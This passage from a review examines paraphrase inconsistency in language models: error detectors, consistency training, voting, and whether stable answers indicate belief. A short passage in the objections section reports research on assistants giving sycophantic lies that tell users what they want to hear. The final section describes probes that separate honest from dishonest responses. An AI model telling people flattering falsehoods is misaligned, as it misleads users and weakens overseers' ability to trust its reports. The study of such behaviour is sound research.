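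*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a safety check for medical software, partly because it requires no retraining and works with different models.

Studies usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

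Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, reword the question instead, because a model may repeat the same mistake as long as the wording stays the same. In their example, a model keeps denying that 3691 is prime when asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" but answers correctly when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?"

One way to detect wording-dependent answers is to check a model's answer against its answers to paraphrases of the question. In tests of this method, GPT-3.5 writes ten equivalent questions, discards any whose meaning has changed, and answers the rest. It then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It compares the questions as well as the answers because opposite answers can make the same claim, as with "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" and "yes" to "Does 3691 have divisors other than 1 and itself?" The warning score is the share of new pairs that differ in meaning from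 the original. In an extended version, a second model answers the same questions, and its disagreements with the original answer add to the score.

| Questions | AUROC, ten samples of the original wording | AUROC, ten rewordings | AUROC, rewordings and a second model (Guanaco-33B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.66 | 0.99 | – |
| Did this state have a senator from this college? | 0.56 | 1.00 | – |
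| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are weak evidence that the detector works. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always "yes", and the researchers supplied "no" as the wrong answer. If GPT-3.5 had said "yes" to every rewording, the detector would have scored 1. The senator questions have the same flaw, with "no" as the right answer every time. HotpotQA and Natural Questions are better tests. On these, rewording the question raised the score by about 0.07 compared with repeating the original question the same number of times, though each set had only about 250 examples.

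### Rewording or just asking again?

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) estimate a model's confidence from how often its answers agree across rewordings of a question. They ask the model ten rewordings of a multiple-choice question with greedy decoding, take the most common answer, and use the fraction of rewordings that produced it as the confidence. If the model answers B to seven of the ten, and B is therefore the final answer, its confidence is 70%. They tried four styles of rewording, from swapping in synonyms to expanding the question with extra context.

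On ARC-Challenge science questions, the table compares the synonym style with a single greedy answer and with repeated sampling of the original wording. The Brier score measures the squared error of the stated probabilities, so it reflects both accuracy and confidence, and lower is better.

| Model and method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one answer | 74.2% | 0.50 | 0.517 |
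| Mistral-7B, original wording resampled | 74.6% | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B, synonyms | 61.9% | 0.85 | 0.512 |
| Llama-2-13B, one answer | 50.8% | 0.50 | 0.983 |
| Llama-2-13B, original wording resampled | 46.2% | 0.75 | 0.679 |
| Llama-2-13B, synonyms | 44.5% | 0.72 | 0.714 |

With Mistral-7B, rewording greatly improved the AUROC but lowered accuracy by 12 points. The two changes are probably related, because bad rewordings create new errors that are easy to flag when the answers vary widely. The Brier score, which takes the lost accuracy into account, hardly changed.

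Yang and colleagues conclude that rewording with greedy decoding gives the best balance of accuracy and calibration, but their figures don't clearly support this. Resampling the original wording had a better Brier score than even the best of the four rewording styles in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Rewording did better for GPT-3.5, perhaps because a program checked the rewordings first.

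The paper also gives a mathematical reason why the method should work. As in the earlier model of nearly tied answers, each rewording shifts the top answer's average lead, m, by a random amount. Here the lead is measured in log-odds, so if only two answers are plausible, the model's own probability for the top one is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

If the shifts follow a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, the share of rewordings that produce the top answer is exactly p, the model's probability for that answer. With a lead of 2, for example, the model's probability is 88%, and 88% of rewordings should produce the top answer. In a test on Mistral-7B, the distribution was approximately logistic.

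On this account, asking a question in different wordings recovers the probability a model assigns to an answer, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. Rewording adds no knowledge, so a model that assigns a wrong answer a much higher probability than any other will give that answer under nearly every wording.

Agreement can also be combined with other signals. Rabinovich and colleagues used PopQA-TP to build a predictor of whether an answer is correct, which also uses the subject's popularity. Agreement alone would be misleading on their religion questions, where the answers were consistent but often wrong.

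### What detection costs

All these methods multiply the number of model calls. With ten rewordings, the procedure in *SAC3* takes 32 calls: one for the original answer, one to write the rewordings, and ten each to check them, answer them and compare the results. Using ten samples of the original wording instead takes 21 calls, because it skips the rewriting and checking. Adding the second model to the full procedure, as Zhang and colleagues did, raises the total from 32 to 54.

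They found that the benefit tapers off beyond about five rewordings, and suggest using two to four. Four rewordings would need 14 model calls, but many can run at the same time, so the delay for a user grows less than the cost.

Semantic entropy takes one model call per sampled answer, and a small entailment model can group the answers by meaning with little compute. For multiple-choice questions, the method in *Just rephrase it!* takes about 20 calls, ten to reword the question and ten to answer the reworded versions, since comparing the answer letters doesn't require a model.

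### Errors that the model repeats

A detector that looks for disagreement cannot flag a wrong answer that never changes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's greedy answer. They tested four kinds of detector on answers to TriviaQA and to SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models and both datasets.

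| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best when errors varied across samples, but it performed near or below chance when they didn't. This follows almost directly from the definition. If all the samples of a wrong answer agree, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. Right answers whose samples varied a little score higher, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

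How well semantic entropy detects errors overall therefore depends on what share of them are self-consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The combined AUROC would be about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent, and 0.57 if three quarters were.

Self-consistent errors seem to make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and varying errors in nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The exact counts depend on the sampling temperature of 0.5, which makes answers less varied than a higher setting would.

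The study repeated one wording, so rewording might have changed some of its self-consistent errors, such as the denial that 3691 is prime. But other errors persist across rewordings. A detector based on the five styles in Hariprasad's medical study would have missed 64% of Gemma 2's errors (77 of 120), because the model gave the same wrong answer in all five.

Using a second model is more promising, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The larger model probably makes fewer errors overall, which partly explains the low overlap.

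The probes in the table are small classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is wrong. The two-model version feeds the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trains another probe on the second model's hidden states, and takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.87 on self-consistent SciQ errors, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B. Even a probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 0.81. A developer could therefore check a closed model's answers with a probe on an open model.

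Training the probes requires many graded answers, perhaps a few thousand, and the probes transfer imperfectly between datasets. The single-model probe, when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

### Voting over several wordings

A system can answer several rewordings of a question and return the most common answer instead of flagging disagreement. This improves accuracy when the right answer is the most common one and reduces it when a wrong answer is. If the model chooses between only two answers, and its answers to five wordings are independent and each have a 60% chance of being right, the most common answer is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the most common answer is right only 32% of the time.

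On the factual benchmarks, the majority figures from Faghih and colleagues count grades, which a working system doesn't have. They therefore don't quite test voting, but they do set an approximate minimum for the accuracy of a real vote. Whenever "correct" is the most common grade, the right answer also wins a vote over answers, because the wrong answers are outnumbered even if they all agree. If the wrong answers are split, the right answer can win even when most are wrong. For example, if five wordings produce Edinburgh, Edinburgh, London, Glasgow and Paris, and Edinburgh is correct, the majority grade is "incorrect" but a vote would return Edinburgh.

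A user's wording is just one of many, so the majority grade is best compared with average accuracy across wordings. For GPT-4.1, the majority grade was correct on 38.4% of SimpleQA questions, against an average of 37.4%, and on 75.1% of TruthfulQA questions, against 73.7%. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the majority grade was below the average (16.3% against 17.4%). The guaranteed gain is therefore small, though a vote over answers could improve accuracy more.

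*Just rephrase it!* tests majority voting, which takes the most common answer across rewordings of a question. In 34 of 36 combinations of three models, three datasets and four rewording styles, that answer was less accurate than the answer to the original question. The models were small ones from 2023 that wrote their own rewordings, and nobody filtered out the bad ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings lost the question's meaning, so voting seems worth trying only with checked paraphrases.

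*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an alternative to counting votes, in which a program shows the model several candidate answers and asks it to choose the most correct one. This could recover a right answer that only one wording produced, but the model must be able to identify that answer as correct. A model that is confidently wrong may choose its usual error again.

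### Self-paraphrasing

Faghih and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation because the model does everything in one reply. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give one answer or say that it doesn't know. The table shows the results on part of SimpleQA before and after adding this prompt. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

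| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3% | 39.5 → 68.2% | 51.3 → 19.4% | 19 → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8% | 50.0 → 50.2% | 10.6 → 8.0% | 44 → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4% | 25.5 → 18.9% | 53.6 → 62.7% | 45 → 49% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8% | 39.2 → 54.0% | 56.7 → 40.2% | 9 → 10% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0% | 3.7 → 10.8% | 95.3 → 87.2% | 21 → 16% |
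| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1% | 2.4 → 21.8% | 97.2 → 77.1% | 17 → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0% | 48.3 → 76.3% | 49.0 → 19.7% | 5 → 5% |

With self-paraphrasing, six of the seven models gave more correct answers but also abstained less. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so only about one in ten of its additional attempts succeeded. Faghih and colleagues take the rise in correct answers as a sign that self-paraphrasing helps models use knowledge they already have, but a simple instruction to guess more often might have had the same effect.

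The method's best result was with GPT-4.1, where correct answers rose by 2.4 points and wrong answers barely increased. With the method, GPT-4o got fewer questions right but abstained more and made far fewer errors, a tradeoff many users would prefer.

The test doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes answers more stable, because each question appeared in only one wording. A model given a different wording may write different paraphrases and still reach a different answer.

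### A training objective for consistency

Elazar and colleagues tried to make BERT itself more consistent. The obvious objective would penalise the model whenever two templates produce different top answers, but a top answer changes abruptly, so it gives the training algorithm no gradual direction in which to improve. They therefore compared the full probability distributions over the permitted answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

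KL(P‖Q) = ∑ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)].

This is zero if P and Q are identical. Since it differs depending on which distribution comes first, they add both directions and sum over all pairs of templates for a fact. If Pₙ is the distribution under template n, the total loss is

L = λ ∑ [KL(Pₙ‖Pₘ) + KL(Pₘ‖Pₙ)] + L(MLM),

where L(MLM) is BERT's ordinary loss for restoring missing words, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term. If one template gives Edinburgh 60% and London 40%, and another gives the reverse, the pair contributes about 0.16.

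The researchers trained BERT-base on just three relations: original languages, television networks and the origins of names. They used three others to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 25, so the training included neither the test relations nor their templates. The table includes versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Accuracy | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy on all wordings |
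|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, unchanged | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Full method | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Without the consistency term | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency over the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Without the ordinary loss | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Always the commonest answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points. Ordinary training on the same templates accounted for 2.7 of those, so the consistency term added about 3. This modest gain carried over to new relations, but the improved model handled paraphrased reading-comprehension questions no better than the original.

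### Why constant answers score well

The version without the ordinary loss reached 80.8% consistency but got only 16.9% of facts right. The consistency term compares answers about the same subject with one another, not with the correct answer. It is zero whether every template gives Edinburgh 60% or every template gives London 60%. A model can reach zero by learning that the templates are equivalent, or by ignoring the prompt and giving everyone the same place of death. Ignoring the prompt is easier because the model doesn't have to retain the facts it has learned.

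A model that always gave the most common answer would have been both more consistent and more accurate than this version of BERT. The ordinary loss keeps the model from collapsing to a single answer because the model must still restore the right words, which differ between subjects.

Any training that rewards only agreement carries the same risk, so Con-RAG combines its similarity reward with other signals. Developers can test for collapse by comparing a model's answers about different subjects. If the model gives the same birthplace to many more people after training, some of its added consistency is worthless, even if its accuracy on common answers looks good.

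### Training the model to check its own wording

In November 2025, Choi fine-tuned chat models on examples whose answers include a comparison of two wordings of the question, without changing the loss. The prompt contains instructions to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option is correct for both, and then choose. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives results on RoParQ test questions that were not in the training data.

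| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | XParaCon | Mathematics: accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8% | 2.186 → 2.629 | 73.8 → 68.5% | 1.924 → 2.316 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 73.5% | 2.663 → 2.854 | 34.4 → 40.5% | 2.728 → 2.617 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 → 82.1% | 2.848 → 2.920 | 94.2 → 95.1% | 4.489 → 4.856 |

Consistency improved in five of six comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, the average standard deviation across wordings fell from 0.22 to 0.16. The exception was Mistral-7B, which became slightly less consistent in mathematics. The paper doesn't discuss this exception and describes the improvement as holding for both subjects. Llama-3.1-8B also became less accurate in mathematics.

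Some of the improvement may come from the new prompt rather than from training. The fine-tuned models also received this prompt during the test, while the original models received a plain one. Testing the original models with the new prompt would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Llama-3.1-8B has a further advantage because Choi selected questions that this model answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would make its answers to those questions look more consistent, through regression to the mean. This may be why it gained the most on general knowledge. The other two models' gains are smaller but more trustworthy.

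The test questions were new, but their paraphrases came from the same two models as those in the training data. The results therefore don't show how well the training works on wordings from other sources, such as real users.

### Newer training methods and edits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, argue that training should teach models to recall a fact correctly in different contexts. They took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples, then added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. This is a much harsher test than paraphrasing, but it shows that a model that answers one prompt the same way every time may still change its answer when the context changes. Their Structure-Aware Training rewards answers that don't depend on the context, and they report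 that it made newly learned facts about 30% less fragile than other training methods.

More varied training text may have the same effect more simply. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on varied biographies, and Jang, Kim and Lee used several forms of request. Both approaches helped models retrieve facts without any consistency term, though mostly in small models and with invented facts. The paraphrase generator from *Hallucination-R1* could supply difficult wordings for such training if someone filters out those that change the question.

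Model editing is less suitable for inconsistency in general, because a developer would first have to find each unstable fact. An edit may also fail to change the answer when the question is worded differently, as with the table in *User as Engram*. Developers therefore need to test an edit on wordings they did not use to make it, and on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same.

### Choosing a method

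The right method depends on whether the developer can change the model's weights and on whether the aim is fewer errors or steadier answers.

| Access | To reduce errors | To stabilise answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Flag disagreement, and have a different model check the answers that agree | Vote over checked rewordings |
| Weights | Train a probe on graded answers, preferably with a second model | Fine-tune for consistency together with a loss that depends on the correct words or answers |

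A developer who can query a model but not inspect its internals can start by asking the original question several times. If the answers vary, they are doubtful and there is no need to reword the question. If they agree, two to four rewordings, checked to make sure they keep the same meaning, will catch some of the remaining errors. When mistakes would be serious, asking a different model is probably more useful than trying a fifth rewording, because comparing a model's own answers cannot reveal errors that it repeats every time.

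Flagging a wording-dependent answer reduces errors only if it leads to a further step, such as searching for a source, referring the question to a person or abstaining. Self-paraphrasing takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but a developer should count the wrong answers as well as the right ones before adopting it.

Developers with access to the weights can fine-tune the model for consistency, which adds no calls when the model answers, an advantage for a busy service. Tests of the fine-tuned model should use relations, questions and paraphrase writers that were not used in training, and should report accuracy alongside consistency. A developer who cares mainly about errors should be wary of training for consistency when the correct answers are unavailable, because it can turn errors that vary, which semantic entropy detects fairly well, into errors that stay the same.

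## Whether consistent answers show that a model has beliefs

Some researchers treat agreement across paraphrases as one condition for saying that a model believes something. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional definition, is a belief that is also true and justified. It is therefore harder to show that a model knows a fact than that it believes one. Inconsistent answers suggest a simple argument against even the weaker claim:

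1. To believe something is, in part, to be disposed to affirm it however someone words the question.
2. Models often change their answer when only the wording changes.
3. So in those cases the models do not believe what they answered.

The argument that inconsistent answers show a lack of belief applies only to answers that change with the wording. GPT-4.1 answered a quarter of the SimpleQA questions correctly under every wording, and the argument gives no reason to deny that it believes those answers.

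Plenty of evidence shows that models change their answers when a question is reworded, though some of the recorded changes come from faulty paraphrases or chance. A switch from "Edinburgh" to "I don't know" is weaker evidence against a belief than a switch to "London", since a person may believe something and still hesitate to assert it. It is harder to say whether belief requires the same answer under every wording, which depends on what a belief is.

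### Three accounts of belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief, on which believing something means matching a familiar pattern of dispositions closely enough. Someone who believes that Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh will normally say so when asked, infer that she died in Scotland, and feel surprised to read that she died in London. When someone matches such a pattern only in part, Schwitzgebel calls it in-between believing. For example, a person who is slowly forgetting an old acquaintance's surname may recall it on some occasions but not others. Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to insist that such a person either has the belief or lacks it.

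On this account, the first premise is too strict. A model that answers "Edinburgh" to nine out of ten wordings of a question, and draws the right conclusions from that answer, matches much of the pattern. If it does so for only five, it is a fair example of in-between believing. But consistent answers alone would not make it a full believer, because the pattern also includes feelings such as surprise, and it is an open question whether models have any.

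Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its behaviour well. He was willing to apply this even to thermostats, and Hase and colleagues quote his remark that "you might as well call the state of the raccoon a belief". On this view, each answer that doesn't fit a supposed belief makes attributing that belief less useful for predicting the system's behaviour, though an occasional one doesn't refute the attribution.

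Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average. Each case came with 16 prompts, three asking how likely the event was and 13 asking for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

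Many of the decisions were equivalent for someone who maximises expected value. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above a third, so the model should accept it in the same cases where it would act if told to use a threshold of 33%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief about a case. The probability that the model chooses to act is then

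logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The values of α and β belong to the prompt and z belongs to the case. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse and showed clear framing effects. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

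This is good evidence that a single degree of belief can summarise much of a strong model's behaviour. But the evidence concerns judgements about uncertain cases, and a model could make those coherently while still recalling a painter's place of death under only some wordings. A simple device could also pass the test quite easily. A program that calculates a kidney risk score and compares it with the relevant threshold would be perfectly predictable. Dennett could accept that the program has one narrow kind of belief, as he did for the thermostat, but many people would take the program's success as a reason to reject the test.

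Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can vary between runs. They had two models start reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each start. Differences in the initial reasoning text typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. Such a belief may therefore belong to one run rather than to the model as a whole. Paraphrase tests normally begin a new run for each wording, so conflicting answers from a reasoning model might be more like two people disagreeing than one person contradicting themselves. This interpretation is less plausible for a simple fact, because every run draws on the same stored parameters.

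On a representational account, a belief is an internal state that stands for a fact and has the right role in producing behaviour. A model could have such a state for Redpath's death in Edinburgh and still answer "London" because the question's wording did not activate it. Inconsistent answers are then only indirect evidence about whether the model has the belief, and researchers have to examine its internal states.

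### Objections to the argument

One reply is that people are inconsistent too. Smolin and Wilder note that people's decisions also change with the framing and violate the rules of probability, yet nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. Elazar and colleagues describe contradictory answers to factual prompts as an error that humans rarely make. Both observations are plausible because they concern different tasks. Framing can affect how people judge risks and bets, but someone who knows where Redpath died is unlikely to name another city because the question uses "passed away" instead of "died". The comparison with people is therefore a weaker defence of a model when its factual answers change than when its judgements do. To measure the difference, researchers would need to give people the same paraphrase sets as models, including questions on which people are only guessing.

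Failing to retrieve a fact is also different from not believing it. A person who can't quite recall their neighbour's name still has a belief about what it is. Similarly, Jang, Kim and Lee replaced one hidden state in a model, and it then produced a capital it had failed to name. This distinction reconciles two seemingly conflicting claims by Faghih and colleagues, that conflicting answers call into question whether a model captures the meaning of the question, and that success on one paraphrase suggests the knowledge is present.

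The distinction helps less when retrieval fails most of the time. If the model answers "Edinburgh" for only one wording in ten, the stored fact has very little effect on what the model does, and on the dispositional account it is barely a belief. The one correct answer may also have been a lucky guess.

Others would say that belief comes in degrees. When two answers are nearly tied, a small shift in confidence can change the model's answer, and the model never firmly believed either one. But this does not explain every change. In the DirectX example, a small change of verb cut BERT's probability for Intel by more than two thirds.

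A model's next-word probabilities may not be degrees of belief, because they also depend on which words usually follow a phrase. Smolin and Wilder treat each response as a noisy measurement of the model's belief rather than as the belief itself. For the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability captured more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other responses combined, so asking for a number may work well for strong models. For weak models, that answer was a much poorer summary of the other responses.

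A further objection is that an assistant may say what suits the conversation rather than what it represents as true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In it, probes of models' hidden states distinguished true from false statements across most kinds of truth, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training a model to be an assistant moved its internal representation of these lies further from those of the other kinds.

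One objection is that an assistant may be telling people what they expect to hear rather than reporting a belief. This objection is most relevant to leading questions and social pressure. Changing "died" to "passed away" in a question about where someone died gives no hint of which city the user would prefer. But the objection also weakens consistency as evidence of belief, because an assistant that repeats a popular answer under ten wordings may be giving it each time because people expect it.

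### Consistency without belief

Consistent answers by themselves are poor evidence of belief. The baseline that always answers with a relation's most common object is perfectly consistent, but it would give the same birthplace for Redpath, Dante and a person who never existed.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more sophisticated case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the one it needs. Its makers could have entered "Edinburgh" for every wording of the question about Redpath, so the machine would pass any paraphrase test. Block denied that it would be intelligent. Someone who judges belief by behaviour alone has trouble agreeing with him. On a representational account, the machine doesn't count as having the belief, because its entries are separate and no common state underlies them.

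Nobody could build a table of that size, but the method in *User as Engram* creates a small version by storing a fact separately for each expected wording of a question. If the answers to two of those wordings match, that shows only that the same answer was stored for both.

Changing the subject of the question immediately reveals a system that gives the same answer to everything. Smolin and Wilder's test would reveal it too, because there would be no differences between cases to predict. Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a table, is harder to detect from its answers alone, but asking about related facts at least makes the table it needs much larger.

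### Two names for one thing

Entity aliases create a different problem for the argument, because a rational person can affirm something about an entity under one name and deny it under another. Gottlob Frege made this point in 1892 with names for the planet Venus, which the ancient Greeks called Hesperus when it appeared in the evening and Phosphorus when it appeared in the morning. Someone who doesn't know that these are the same planet can believe that Hesperus is visible tonight and that Phosphorus is not, without making a logical error.

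In a 1979 puzzle by Saul Kripke, Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe, from what he hears, that "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and concludes that "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city, and he sincerely affirms both sentences. Kripke argued that there is no satisfactory answer to whether Pierre believes London is pretty.

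Nishida and colleagues give the example of Pelé, whose full name was Edson Arantes do Nascimento. A football fan who has never heard the full name could say what sport Pelé played but not what sport Edson Arantes do Nascimento played. The fan still has a belief about Pelé. Similarly, Pythia-12B may have a belief about David Guetta's occupation but not have learned that Jack Back is his pseudonym. Its different answer for Jack Back counts against its having that belief only if it can link both names to the same person.

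The defence does not cover ordinary paraphrases, which do not depend on knowing that two names refer to the same thing. Pierre answers consistently as long as the name stays the same, so the defence does not apply to a model that changes its answer when only the verb changes.

### Tests that require more than agreement

Hase and colleagues drew their criteria from philosophical work on animal belief. Under these criteria, a believer should be consistent, respond to new information, and combine it with its other beliefs. They tested models with about 100 million parameters that they had fine-tuned to check facts or answer questions. On a set of questions called zsRE, the models gave the same output for both questions in 69.5% of paraphrase pairs. On a set the researchers built from Wikidata, the figure was 25.8%.

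The lower figure is hard to interpret. The paraphrases in the Wikidata set change the subject's name as well as the relation, so some of the disagreement may arise because the model doesn't recognize that two names refer to the same thing, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus. Some items also have several correct answers. The chemist Mary Good received more than one award, for example, so a model that names different ones in different answers has not contradicted itself.

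The researchers tested logical consistency with pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", where the first statement implies the second. When a model correctly accepted the first statement, it judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. When it wrongly denied the second, it rejected the first, as logic requires, only 16.5% of the time. Both figures reflect the same mistake, which is to accept that vipers are vertebrates but deny that they have brains. They differ because this mistake is a small share of the cases in which the model accepted the first statement, but a large share of the much smaller number in which it denied the second.

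Hase and colleagues also edited individual answers to see what else changed. Correcting an answer raised agreement across its paraphrases from 24.7% to 84.6% on the Wikidata set, so consistency is fairly easy to create. But the edits also changed more than half of the answers to unrelated questions about the same person, such as where Mary Good studied. In a separate test on true/false claims, changing one judgement altered others with no apparent logic. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities to a limited extent. The models are now five years old and tiny by current standards, so their scores are less relevant today than the tests themselves.

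Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal representation:

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true beliefs on subjects where the model should know the answer | Paris is in France |
| Coherence | Logical consistency, and the same belief after rephrasing | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
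| Uniformity | One way of reading the representation that works across subjects | The same method works for cities and for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Changing its belief that umbrellas keep people dry changes its advice for a rainy day |

Many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Researchers still look for them because a model's behaviour gives limited evidence, while its hidden states can be inspected and altered directly. Each standard for deciding whether a representation counts as a belief is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. Probes that classified statements as true or false from hidden states with over 80% accuracy fell to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences. Coherence isn't enough to identify a belief either, since a representation of what most Westerners think would be nearly as coherent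 as a representation of what is true.

Comparing a model's answers to paraphrased questions directly tests only part of the coherence standard. It doesn't show whether the same representation underlies the answers or whether the model uses that representation for anything else.

### Neighbouring facts

Xu and colleagues published a test in January 2026 that looks at related facts instead of rewordings. They built a set of 2,000 questions whose answers do not change over time, each with about eight questions on neighbouring facts. If a question asks who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, the neighbours might concern other parts of that person's career. The score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question, p*, by the geometric mean of the shares for its m neighbours:

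S = p* · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m).

If a model is always right on the main question and four of its eight neighbours, but right only half the time on the other four, its score is 0.71. If it always gets even one neighbour wrong, its score is zero.

They then considered only questions that a model had answered with perfect consistency, so repeating the question could not have distinguished them. Before asking again, they added misleading context. In some cases other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed the wrong person, and in others the misleading text came from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly for the 35% of facts with the lowest scores and the 35% with the highest.

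| Model | Other agents: low / high score | Misleading source: low / high score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% / 84.0% | 79.2% / 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% / 82.4% | 75.2% / 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% / 88.1% | 77.8% / 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% / 81.3% | 80.3% / 88.2% |

Facts with well-known neighbours were 8 to 12 points more resistant in every comparison. This adds to the evidence from paraphrase agreement, because a lookup table or a memorised sentence could produce a steady answer without any of the surrounding knowledge. The result is a correlation, though, and the neighbours all concern the correct answer, so a high score may largely mean that the model has read a lot about that person or thing. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not compared the score with human judgements of genuine understanding.

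A model may still hold a belief after giving way to misleading context. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which inspired part of the test, some people repeated a group's wrong answer while privately disagreeing. The models may have done something similar. After pressure from other agents, Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider its answer, and its accuracy on the low-scoring facts rose from 70.8% to 83.5%, so it had evidently not lost those facts.

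### Whether internal truth signals survive rewording

If a model represents a statement as true, a probe should still be able to detect this when the statement is reworded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models by adding typing errors to statements, negating them, reversing their word order or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. For every model and dataset tested, the separation weakened as the wording became less familiar. It weakened even on questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form.

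Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so their result shows that the signal itself had become harder to find, not just that old probes failed on new wordings. But few users write with inverted word order, so the study is better evidence about strange wordings than about ordinary paraphrases.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used milder changes, such as replacing words with synonyms or translating questions into another language and back. The researchers found a direction in the hidden states that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on TruthfulQA. On paraphrases, its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and these two methods lowered it by about the same amount. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on incorrect responses, so the direction may reflect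 that training more than any ordinary representation of truth. They also kept the original direction instead of training a new one, so the signal may still have been present in a different direction.

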